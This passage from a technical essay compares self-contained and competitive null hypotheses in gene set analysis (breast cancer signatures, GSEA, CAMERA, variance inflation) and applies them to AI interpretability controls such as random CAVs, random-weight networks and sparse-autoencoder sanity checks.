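The main comparison involved 47 published breast cancer signatures. Venet and colleagues confirmed that 42 of them were associated with survival, so most of the original findings held up against a null of no association. They then compared each signature with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Only 18 had a stronger association than the best 5% of random signatures, and 11 had a weaker association than the random median. (The paper's abstract says that 28 failed to beat the random signatures, which would leave 19 successes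 instead of 18.)

The results were similar for another measure of outcome and in a second group of patients. Across the four combinations of outcome measure and patient group, between 29% and 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. Signature size also mattered, since more than 90% of random signatures with over 100 genes were significant.

#### The role of proliferation

Venet and colleagues traced most of these associations to proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Tumours with more dividing cells tend to have worse outcomes, and dividing cells express thousands of genes differently. To measure proliferation, the researchers used data from 36 healthy tissues to find the 131 genes (the top 1%) most closely correlated with PCNA, a gene whose protein helps copy DNA. They used the median expression of these genes in a tumour as its proliferation index.

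They then used regression to remove the part of each gene's expression that the index predicted. This made the published signatures' associations with survival much weaker, although a few remained strong. Any change that damages the data could weaken associations, so they repeated the adjustment after shuffling the index values among the patients. The associations were unaffected, which is good evidence that they had weakened because the proliferation signal was removed.

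Some earlier researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues found that this did not work, because 58% of the measured genes were correlated with the index. A signature can therefore carry the proliferation signal even if it contains no gene that a curator would link to cell division.

Venet and colleagues stress that these results do not show that proliferation drives breast cancer, because the adjustment is also based on correlations. The signatures can still be useful to doctors, since a signature can predict survival accurately even if the process it is named after has nothing to do with the outcome. The study undermines only the inference that a process is important because its signature is significantly associated with survival.

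#### A published reply

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, disputed the study by Venet and colleagues while defending their own 17-gene signature. They pointed out that the three unrelated signatures had only modest effects, with hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of the two groups of patients, between 1.8 and 2.4. They also objected that Venet and colleagues had counted associations in either direction. A real signature predicts which patients will do worse, so Liu and colleagues argued that counting only associations in the predicted direction should halve the number of chance successes, and that specifying which genes should go up and which should go down should halve it again.

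Even if both reductions applied in full, the share of random signatures that were significant would fall only from 77% to about 19%, still far above the test's intended maximum false positive rate of 5%.

Liu and colleagues also objected that a meaningful signature should work in several groups of patients, while the three unrelated signatures had been tested in only one. They tried the mouse-defeat signature on other patients and found hazard ratios of about 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, so it had little or no predictive value. This is a fair criticism of that example, but these patients all had HER2-positive tumours, a subtype that makes up about a fifth of breast cancers. Venet and colleagues had noted that proliferation predicts outcomes mainly in tumours with oestrogen receptors, so a random signature may well do worse in a HER2-positive group. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their main comparison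 in a second group of patients.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless adopted the competitive comparison. Their own signature ranked second, twelfth and second in three analyses against 1,000 random signatures of matching size and composition, while the mouse-defeat signature ranked between 124th and 368th. They recommended requiring any new signature to outperform at least 95% of such random signatures. Both sides thought that a published signature should have to beat random ones, although they disagreed about how often random signatures succeed.

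### Restandardisation

Drawing random genes takes account of how strongly the disease affects genes in general, but it breaks up the correlations within a set. Shuffling the labels preserves those correlations but removes the disease's effect from every gene, including those outside the set. Efron and Tibshirani proposed restandardisation to combine the advantages of both methods.

They illustrated the problem with label shuffling using data on 3,226 genes from 15 breast cancer patients in two classes. They drew 129 random sets of 25 genes and scored each set by its genes' average absolute difference between the classes. When they shuffled the labels and set the false discovery rate at 10%, 113 of the 129 sets counted as enriched.

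This happened because differences across the whole data set were larger with the real labels than with shuffled ones. Individual genes scored 1.17 on average (standard deviation 0.82) with the real labels and 0.82 (standard deviation 0.60) with shuffled labels. Almost any group of genes would therefore score higher with the real labels.

Restandardisation moves the shuffled scores onto the scale of the real ones. If S* is a set's score after a shuffle, the adjusted score is

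S** = real mean + (real standard deviation / shuffled standard deviation) × (S* − shuffled mean)

The means and standard deviations are calculated from the individual genes' scores. For example, a shuffled set score of 0.90 becomes 1.17 + (0.82/0.60) × (0.90 − 0.82), or about 1.28. A real set score of 1.25 would exceed the original shuffled score but not the adjusted one. The p-value is the share of adjusted scores that exceed the set's real score.

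In the seven-gene example, the average difference is 4 for both the set and all seven genes. Restandardisation therefore puts the set exactly in the middle of the null distribution, with a p-value of about 0.5. The evidence that A, B and C are associated with the disease no longer lowers the p-value, because the other genes are, on average, associated with it just as strongly.

Restandardisation is a compromise, and Efron and Tibshirani say it can fail. They show that it improves inferences in several situations, such as when the set is a random draw or the genes are uncorrelated. But curators don't choose gene sets at random, so neither kind of shuffling fully reflects how a set was selected for testing.

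### Which null GSEA tests

GSEA shuffles the labels, as a self-contained test does, but its score compares the set with the other genes. Goeman and Bühlmann call it a hybrid. Maleki and colleagues list a hybrid null hypothesis as a third type.

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the disease and every gene, so the shuffled scores show what would happen if no measured gene, inside or outside the set, were associated with the disease. Strictly, a small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis. But because of how the score works, a set usually gets a small p-value only if its genes cluster in the ranking. If a disease affected all genes equally, the set's genes would be scattered through the list and GSEA would be unlikely to flag them. Users therefore tend to read the result as an answer to the competitive question.

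Goeman and Bühlmann object that this reading has no guaranteed error rate. Label shuffling controls false positives when no gene is associated with the disease, but it is unclear how it behaves when many genes are associated and the set is typical of the rest. Efron and Tibshirani are more favourable, pointing out that GSEA compares the set with the other genes after every shuffle, which is in effect a built-in restandardisation. On data from 50 cancer cell lines, their own restandardised test found eight significant sets, which closely matched GSEA's results.

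The mismatch between the score and the shuffling may also reduce power. Tian and colleagues reanalysed the diabetes data with a two-sided version of GSEA and found no significant sets, even at a false discovery rate of 10%. Their Q1 test found eight at 5%. Some or all of those eight may be false positives, because the Q1 test shuffles genes, so correlation among the genes in a set can make the set significant even if it has no association with the disease.

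### What comparisons of the methods found

*On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* (Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that compared gene set methods. Self-contained tests generally had more power, and in one study they remained the most sensitive as the number of samples fell. GSEA with label shuffling needs more data. In another study, it found nothing when there were few samples, which suggested a minimum of about 10.

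Geistlinger's team compared ten methods and found that most self-contained tests flagged a larger share of gene sets than competitive ones did. GSEA and three other competitive methods usually flagged none. Two self-contained tests, GlobalTest and SAM-GS, flagged every random set of more than 50 genes. Another study, however, found that GlobalTest flagged fewer sets than competitive methods.

Whether those random sets were false positives depends on the null hypothesis. Suppose a disease changes 10% of all genes. The probability that a random set of 50 genes contains at least one affected gene is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The self-contained null is false for nearly every such set, so a test that flags them all is working correctly. The same results would be false positives if the analyst wanted to know which sets are unusually affected.

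Competitive tests can also reject their own null hypothesis too often when it is true. In a simulation by Maciejewski, no gene was associated with the disease, but genes within a set were correlated, and competitive tests that shuffled genes produced too many false positives. Shuffling the people's labels avoids this problem if there are enough people.

It is less clear which kind of test best identifies the biology behind a disease. Geistlinger's team found that competitive methods were better at ranking relevant gene sets near the top, but an earlier comparison by Tarca's team found no clear difference. Researchers rarely know which sets matter in real data, so as a substitute, many of these studies take data on a disease such as breast cancer and check how highly each method ranks the gene set that curators named after it.

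## Which null hypothesis a random-concept control tests

A random-concept control repeats an analysis on something with no intended meaning, such as a batch of random photographs or a random direction in a layer's activation space. Researchers use these controls in several ways, and the choice can change the result. In an example below, a TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes has a p-value far below 0.0001 if the analyst compares averages, but about 0.2 if they rank the score among the same controls.

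### Six comparisons and their null hypotheses

The table lists six comparisons in use and applies a distinction from genomics between self-contained and competitive nulls. Self-contained nulls concern the concept alone, while competitive nulls compare it with a background set of alternatives.

| Comparison | Null hypothesis | Kind | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed score of 0.5 | On average, a step towards stripes raises the zebra score on exactly half the zebra photographs | Self-contained | The stripe direction moves the zebra score one way more often than the other |
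| Random image sets | The striped photographs behave like one more random batch | Competitive if the analyst ranks scores, but close to self-contained if the analyst compares averages | If ranked: the striped photographs have a more consistent effect than arbitrary batches |
| Shuffled concept labels | It makes no difference which photographs carry the label "striped" | Competitive | The real grouping has a more consistent effect than other groupings of the same photographs |
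| Random directions | The stripe direction has no more consistent an effect than a randomly chosen direction | Competitive | The stripe direction is unusual among directions in that layer |
| Other meaningful concepts | Stripes have no more consistent an effect than dots, mesh and the rest of the list | Competitive | Stripes matter more than the other concepts on the list |
| A network with random weights | A network without the learned computation gives an equally strong result | Neither | Training contributed to the result |

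The null hypothesis of exactly 0.5 is false for almost any direction, because a step along it rarely raises the score on exactly half of the photographs and lowers it on the other half. With enough runs, almost any concept will therefore be statistically significant.

The conclusion a competitive test supports depends on the background set. Random photographs have no property in common, so photographs that share any visible property, such as a dark sky, may have a more consistent effect. If the striped photographs rank above random batches, they probably share something that affects the zebra score, but it need not be stripes. Comparing stripes with other meaningful concepts is a stricter test, but analysts rarely have enough of them. With only dots and mesh for comparison, stripes would rank first one time in three by chance, and a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 other concepts. Stripes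 could also rank first because the other concepts have almost no effect.

In genomics, shuffling labels gives a self-contained test because the labels record the outcome, such as who has the disease. Concept labels mark which photographs belong to the concept, so shuffling them is more like moving genes in and out of a gene set.

Shuffled labels can be a weak or a strict control, depending on what the shuffling destroys. *PhysSAE* (2026) examined networks trained to solve physics equations, using concepts that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across locations destroys this smoothness, so every concept passed, scoring more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average. But untrained networks also compute many smooth functions, so these results were not evidence of learning.

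*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) found shuffled labels to be the stricter of two controls. The study estimated directions in a language model that represent which answer a cue points to, then intervened on them. One control used random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they tended to point where activations normally vary. This tests whether any typical direction would change the output. The other control shuffled the answer labels and repeated the whole fitting procedure, which also accounts for effects the procedure itself produces.

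### Why a score of 0.9 may be unremarkable

Random CAVs tend to score about 0.5 on average, but the average does not show how widely their scores are spread. A score of 0.9 is remarkable if most random CAVs score between 0.45 and 0.55, but not if their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

A simple model shows what determines the spread. Suppose the gradient of the zebra score on each photograph is μ, which is the same for every zebra photograph, plus noise that differs between photographs. The noise is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ in each of the layer's d coordinates.

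For a direction v of length 1, the sensitivity on one photograph is μ · v plus noise with standard deviation σ. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity is therefore

TCAV = Φ(μ · v / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. If v is a random direction in a space with many dimensions, μ · v is approximately |μ|z/√d, where |μ| is the length of μ and z is a standard normal variable. The score of a random direction is then approximately

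TCAV ≈ Φ(rz), with r = |μ| / (σ√d)

The typical length of the noise is σ√d, so r compares the part of the gradient that all zebra photographs share with the part specific to each photograph. Because z is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average score is 0.5 for every value of r, and r affects only the spread of the scores.

| r | Standard deviation of random scores | Random directions scoring above 0.9 or below 0.1 | Score needed for a two-sided p-value of 0.05 |
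|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 20% | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 52% | 0.99996 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 67% | above 0.99999999 |

When r is 1, the scores of random directions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 has a two-sided p-value of 0.2. When r is 2, even a perfect score on 100 zebra photographs is not significant, because about 22% of random directions would score exactly 0 or 1. The shared part of the gradient resembles cell proliferation in the breast cancer data, a widespread signal that made most random gene signatures significant.

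A test that compares averages does not detect this problem. Suppose r is 1, and an analyst fits 30 CAVs for stripes and 30 random CAVs. The stripes scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the random scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Welch's t-test gives a t of about 7.4 and a p-value far below 0.0001. Yet about six of the 30 random CAVs would score at least as far from 0.5 as stripes do. The t-test shows that stripes differ from the average random CAV. That average is close to 0.5 for any network, so the test is nearly the same as testing stripes against 0.5.

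#### How well the model fits real networks

The model is only an illustration, since real gradients are not a shared part plus equal, independent noise in every coordinate. But there is some evidence that random scores can be widely spread. In the extreme case, where everything after the chosen layer is linear, σ is 0 and every direction scores 0 or 1. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* found that concept scores moved further from 0.5 in layers closer to the output, and attributed this to the rest of the network becoming more nearly linear. In the model, r likewise rises as the gradients become more alike.

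In the same study, the researchers made an indirect measurement by testing whether texture concepts affected the class "great white shark", a pairing they chose because it seemed unrelated. Before correction for multiple tests, 100% of the TCAV results were significant in a t-test, 80% in a comparison with random directions and 60% in a comparison with shuffled labels. The researchers concluded that the t-test underestimates the spread of null scores. However, nobody knows whether the network ignores texture in sharks, so some of these results may not be false positives.

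*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result for directions in the space of a language model's weights. The average effect of a random direction is zero, and the typical size of the effect falls with the square root of the number of weights. The study therefore treats the null as "a distribution rather than a point".

The scores of random CAVs may also be more widely spread than those of random directions. A CAV fitted to photographs tends to point where the activations vary, which may be only a small part of the space. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, its activations vary in only 250 of them, and the shared part of the gradient lies within those 250. Then d is 250 instead of 1,000 in the formula for random CAVs, which doubles r. If r was 0.5 for directions from the whole space, it is 1 for random CAVs, and the share scoring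 above 0.9 or below 0.1 rises from 1% to 20%. An ordinary CAV would then look exceptional when compared with directions drawn evenly from the whole space.

Analysts can check the spread directly by plotting the scores of a few hundred random CAVs. This adds little work, because the usual test already requires them to fit random CAVs.

### Networks with random weights

The last comparison in the table keeps the concept and changes the network. It tests the computational null hypothesis that a network without the learned computation would give an equally strong result. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with these shows whether training improves predictions beyond what the architecture, tokenization and fitted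 readout already achieve.

The idea has a well-known precedent in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they ran did not correct for multiple comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper since revised, repeats the exercise with a language model. The authors gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged the activations over each sentence, extracted the main patterns of variation at each layer and tested whether each pattern correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. The authors deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expected that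 a correction would remove these results.

Probes trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not change this, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. They depend on the words the network receives, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "terrible" are usually negative. The dead salmon's brain, by contrast, held no information about the photographs. The mistake would be to conclude from the probes' accuracy that the random network had learned to compute sentiment.

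#### Testing against random networks

The paper proposes running the same analysis on B networks with random weights and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The test was tried on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each time.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. But the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so the test may have lacked the power to detect it.

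The second task was to identify parts of speech. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the differences were much smaller than when compared with guessing.

In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from a small language model, Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. If the probes had been compared only with guessing, the whole result would have seemed to come from the model's internal computation, although the embeddings already contained most of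 it.

The null hypothesis depends on which weights are randomised. Randomising all of them tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers tests whether those layers added anything. The paper suggests other options, including randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained network and rotating the activations at random. Some of these don't suit every analysis. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change the accuracy of a ridge regression probe, because the refitted probe rotates with them.

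Random weights can be a poor control for methods that use gradients. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* rejected them because gradients were orders of magnitude larger in a freshly initialised network than in the trained one, so a difference between the two would mostly reflect scale. TCAV scores avoid this problem because they use only the sign of each sensitivity. But *Robust Semantic Interpretability* points out that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false positive rate there may not carry over to trained ones.

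#### Why passing is a low bar

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes four ways in which an explanation can fail. In the zebra example, they could look like this:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with a new batch of random photographs, or the analyst tested many concepts without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** the analyst represents stripes as one direction, but no single direction fits the network well.
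- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and the evidence cannot separate them.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the analyst shows that a probe can read stripes from the activations, and reports that the network uses them.

Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparison with random networks catches many mismatches between what is measured and what is claimed. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. In its example, a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either component alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so an analyst who finds only A has an explanation that fits perfectly and would easily beat a random network but leaves out half the mechanism.

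The paper therefore calls the removal of dead-salmon results a low bar. The bar is also low because training changes almost everything in a network. A network trained on animal photographs probably represents grass, sky and fur better than a random one, so probes for all three could pass, whether or not those concepts affect the zebra score. The self-contained null has the same weakness in comparisons of cancerous and normal tissue.

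Comparing a network with others trained on different tasks is a stricter test. For each equation, *PhysSAE* used five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of this group. Passing this test is evidence that the result depends on learning the particular task, not just on learning in general.

A concept can fail the test and still matter to the model's decisions. Redness, for example, is easy to read from pixels, and many random networks will preserve it. A probe for redness might therefore do equally well on a trained and a random network, even if the trained network relies heavily on redness to recognise fire engines.

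### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Concepts made of SAE features need a similar check. Researchers often label features with automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages or words activate the feature. The feature's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

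Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score requires a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding.

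In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure an SAE finds comes from the text itself. An embedding that is a sum of a few components can be written as x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which changes the directions but keeps the same few components active, so an SAE can still find them.

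The features did differ in a way that the scores did not capture. In the random networks, they tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which may mean they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained networks.

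#### Later results

In 2026, researchers looked for better ways to tell trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores on a random version of the language model GPT-2. But the random network's features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different starting point, so they propose stability as an additional check. This check may not work everywhere, since features from untrained networks replicated at least as well as those from trained ones in the particle study.

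*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a much clearer difference by looking for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. The researchers looked for 175 known features in random versions of three language models and counted a feature as found if its detection score was at least 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. They found none in Qwen or Gemma and 11 in Mistral. An open-ended search turned up only one candidate in 600 attempts, and it responded to an incoherent mixture of words. The study used only one random version of each model, but its results show that random networks fail some tests of interpretability.

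Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a different null hypothesis, that the SAE's learning does not improve the results. They kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. One version fixed the feature directions at random values. Another did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its feature directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

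The random baselines scored close to ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Korznikov and colleagues describe this result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

The soft-frozen version was the closest match, but it is not a purely random control. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE could still learn a lot.

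The versions with fully fixed parts did worse than an ordinary SAE on some measures. They accounted for about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. These measures can therefore detect some of what an SAE learns.

Probing was much less informative. At one setting, the SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and the researchers chose whichever one best matched the concept. With so many features, some will match by chance. An analyst should therefore compare the best feature with the best of 73,728 random ones, since a single random feature would be far too easy to beat.

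## What counts as an independent repetition

The meaning of a p-value depends on what changes between repetitions of a study. In TCAV, usually only the random photographs change. These repetitions require only computing time, but the t-test counts each one as new evidence.

### Patients or genes

In statistics, a sampling unit is whatever varies independently between repetitions. Mubeen and colleagues explain that in gene set tests, the unit is the patient if the analyst shuffles disease labels and the gene if the analyst draws random sets of genes. Drawing random sets treats genes as independent.

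Measurements of different genes in the same patient are not independent, because cells switch many genes on and off together. If one gene in a pathway is unusually active in a patient, others in the pathway probably are too. *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data* (2020) describes the standard model for patient sampling, in which patients are independent but the genes measured in any one patient may be correlated. A study of 20 patients and 10,000 genes therefore has 20 independent repetitions, not 200,000.

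### The variance inflation factor

Suppose a set contains m genes, each with a test statistic that has a variance of 1. If the genes are independent, the variance of their average is 1/m. If they are correlated, the variance also includes a covariance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and the total is

variance of the average = (1/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × mean correlation]

The expression in square brackets is the variance inflation factor (VIF).

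For a set of 50 genes with a mean correlation of 0.05, the variance inflation factor is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.45, or 1.86, so a z-score of 2.5 shrinks to about 1.35 and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.012 to 0.18. The 50 genes provide as much information as 50/3.45, or about 14, independent ones. At this correlation, even a set of several thousand genes provides less information than 20 independent genes.

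A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to see in a plot of one gene against another, but it can greatly increase a test's false positive rate. In *Camera*, Wu and Smyth (2012) simulated 10,000 genes in two groups of four samples, with no true differences between the groups. The 100 genes in the test set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, and the rest were uncorrelated. Four tests that treat genes as independent rejected the null hypothesis in 37% to 42% of the simulations, at a significance threshold of 0.05. This is close to what the formula predicts, since a VIF of 5.95 would push about 42% of z-scores past the usual cutoff.

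Wu and Smyth also measured correlations in more than 3,000 curated gene sets. In breast tumours, 96% of the sets had a positive average correlation. Even in sorted cells from genetically identical mice, nearly half of the VIFs were significantly above 1. The average correlation across all measured genes was close to zero, so random sets of genes are a poor control for curated sets. Without these correlations, the average of a random set varies less than that of a curated set of the same size.

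### How CAMERA corrects for correlation

Wu and Smyth's solution is CAMERA, a competitive test that estimates the VIF from the data. It first subtracts the average of each experimental group from every gene's expression levels. What remains shows how the genes vary together between samples in the same group. CAMERA uses this to estimate the average correlation within the set, then compares the set with the other genes:

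t = (average inside the set − average outside) / (s × √(VIF/m₁ + 1/m₂))

Here s is the standard deviation of the gene statistics, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of genes inside and outside the set. An ordinary two-sample t-test has a 1 in place of the VIF. The degrees of freedom, which determine how large t must be to count as significant, depend on the number of samples, not the number of genes. CAMERA can therefore test a competitive null hypothesis without treating each gene as a separate repetition. In the simulation above, its false positive rate was 4.8%.

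The correction reduces power somewhat. In simulations where the genes were independent and all 100 in the set changed slightly, an uncorrected test detected the change 72% of the time. CAMERA detected it 70% of the time with 30 samples and 59% with eight, because a few samples give only a rough estimate of the correlation. When the correlation was 0.05, CAMERA's power was only about 50%, even though the change was twice as large. Most of this further loss is unavoidable because correlated genes contain less information.

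Dropping the assumption of independence can also make a test miss true effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* (2019) applied CAMERA to seven real datasets in which a test that assumed independence had flagged both a true gene set and a false one. CAMERA removed the false result in all seven but missed the true set in two.

CAMERA can also correct too much. In *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, Yaari, Bolen and colleagues (2013) randomly split one group of hepatitis C patients 10,000 times, so there was no real difference to find. For a set of genes that respond to the drug interferon, the false positive rate was 68.5% when they ignored correlation, 2% with CAMERA's correction and 5.2% with their own method. They attribute CAMERA's lower rate to its assumption that all genes in a set are equally variable. Shuffling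 patient labels avoids this assumption, but they note that it performs poorly with about seven or fewer patients per group.

With plenty of samples, the loss of power may be small. In *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods*, Ma, Shojaie and Michailidis (2019) added artificial effects to breast cancer data with at least 100 samples per group. CAMERA was among the most powerful methods they tested, although it did worse when they shuffled the sample labels first.

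Later versions of the software weaken the correction by default. According to the manual entry by Wu and Smyth, CAMERA used to estimate the correlation separately for each set but now uses a preset value. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* suggests 0.01, describing it as a compromise between strict error control and rankings that biologists can interpret. In the example with 50 genes, this lowers the VIF from 3.45 to 1.49 and makes the result significant again (z = 2.05, p = 0.04). *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* (2026) tested its three diabetes datasets with preset correlations of 0.01 and 0.05 and with estimated ones. This check is sensible because a result that is significant only with the 0.01 preset depends on an assumption about how correlated the genes are.

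### When 1,538 transcripts count as five

*Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* (Taguchi and Turki, 2026) is an extreme case. Orphan genes have no recognisable counterparts in other species. Taguchi and Turki compared diseased and healthy tissue from the same patients to test whether transcripts (RNA copies) of these genes changed more than other transcripts that were equally rare and hard to detect. They used CAMERA, then repeated the test with the patient as the unit of analysis.

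| Disease | Orphan transcripts | VIF | Equivalent number of independent transcripts | p-value from CAMERA | Patients | p-value by patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 1,538 | 285 | 5.4 | 0.11 | 24 | 0.0008 |
| Cancer of the larynx | 611 | 13.4 | 45.7 | 0.15 | 57 | 0.016 |
| Liver cancer | 649 | 47.7 | 13.6 | 0.21 | 70 | 0.000000001 |

In the psoriasis data, the average correlation among orphan transcripts was 0.185, which gives a VIF of 1 + 1,537 × 0.185, or about 285. CAMERA's result was not significant, even though orphan transcripts had fallen by about 20% relative to the controls. To test by patient, Taguchi and Turki averaged the change across each patient's orphan transcripts, subtracted the average for the controls and ran a t-test on the 24 differences. Correlation between transcripts makes each patient's difference less precise, but it doesn't make one patient's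 result depend on another's.

The two tests are not perfectly comparable. The patient test estimated a fall of 8% instead of 20%, and Taguchi and Turki warn that the VIF of 285 may be too high because it comes from a small sample. CAMERA may also have counted variation that the patient test removed. According to *Principal component gene set enrichment (PCGSE)* (2015), CAMERA ignores all correlations except those within the tested set. If orphan and control transcripts rise and fall together, subtracting one average from the other cancels the shared variation, but CAMERA still counts it as noise.

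Adding patients doesn't remove a flaw that they all share. Taguchi and Turki excluded a fourth dataset because its healthy and diseased samples seemed to have gone through different laboratory processing. On their main measure, it showed an effect 13 times as large as the other three datasets did. Recruiting more patients in the same way would have produced a more precise estimate with the same error.

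### Repeated TCAV runs as false replicates

The runs in the original TCAV test all share one set of striped photographs, so the t-test against 0.5 can become significant just because the analyst adds more runs. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10 runs,

t = 0.02 / (0.05/√10) ≈ 1.3

and the p-value is about 0.24. With 500 runs, t is about 8.9 and the p-value is far below 0.0001. If the average and standard deviation stay the same, 27 runs are enough for significance at the 0.05 level. The analyst has learned nothing more about stripes, and has only paid for more computing time.

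The calculation is correct for the narrow claim that these particular striped photographs would give an average score other than 0.5 over all possible random batches. But analysts usually want to make a claim about stripes in general, and another 30 striped photographs might give a different average.

Suppose changing the striped photographs shifts the average score with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variance of an average over s runs is then

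0.10² + 0.05²/s

More runs shrink only the second term. With 500 runs, the true standard error is still 0.10, and a score of 0.52 is 0.2 standard errors from 0.5.

The VIF gives the same answer. Two runs with the same striped photographs have a correlation of 0.10²/(0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.8, so the VIF for 500 runs is 1 + 499 × 0.8, or about 400. The 500 runs therefore contain as much information as about 1.25 independent runs. However, the analyst can't estimate this correlation from runs that all use the same striped photographs. CAMERA estimates correlations between genes by comparing several samples, and one set of striped photographs is equivalent to only one sample.

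The random batches may overlap too. In their image experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau drew each batch from a pool of 1,000 images and fitted 50 CAVs at a time. With 300 images per batch, that is 15,000 draws, so each image appears about 15 times on average. Reusing images this way is reasonable for studying how CAVs vary, but the runs are independent only if we treat the pool as fixed.

### What to resample for a wider claim

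The analyst has to repeat whichever part of the experiment the claim generalises over.

| Claim | What must vary between repetitions |
|---|---|
| These striped photographs give a consistent result for these zebras in this network | The random photographs |
| Stripes give a consistent result, whichever photographs represent them | The striped photographs |
| The result holds for zebra photographs in general | The zebra photographs |
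| Networks trained this way respond to stripes | The training run, with a new random seed each time |

To generalise to new striped photographs, an analyst could collect 300 of them, split them into ten sets of 30 and fit 20 CAVs for each set. The t-test should then use the ten set averages, not the 200 separate scores, just as an analyst would average over transcripts within each patient. Fitting more CAVs per set makes each average more precise but doesn't increase the sample size, which is the number of sets. If all 300 photographs come from one search engine, the result may still not apply to striped photographs from elsewhere.

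Concept photographs are often too scarce for this. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples on average, while random images are almost unlimited. An analyst with 50 examples can use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 50 photographs from them with replacement and fitting a new CAV each time. The spread of the resulting scores estimates how much the score depends on the choice of examples.

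The number of zebra photographs also limits precision. If 52 out of 100 photographs have a positive sensitivity, the standard error from the choice of photographs alone is √(0.52 × 0.48/100), or 0.05. Even if the analyst knows the CAV perfectly, a score of 0.52 is therefore well within the range expected when exactly half of all zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity.

For claims about a type of network, the sample size is the number of trained networks. The analyst has to fit new CAVs in each one, because the same direction in two networks' activation spaces may not represent the same concept. Training and testing several networks takes a lot of compute, but a claim about one deployed model doesn't require it.

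### A permutation test for concepts

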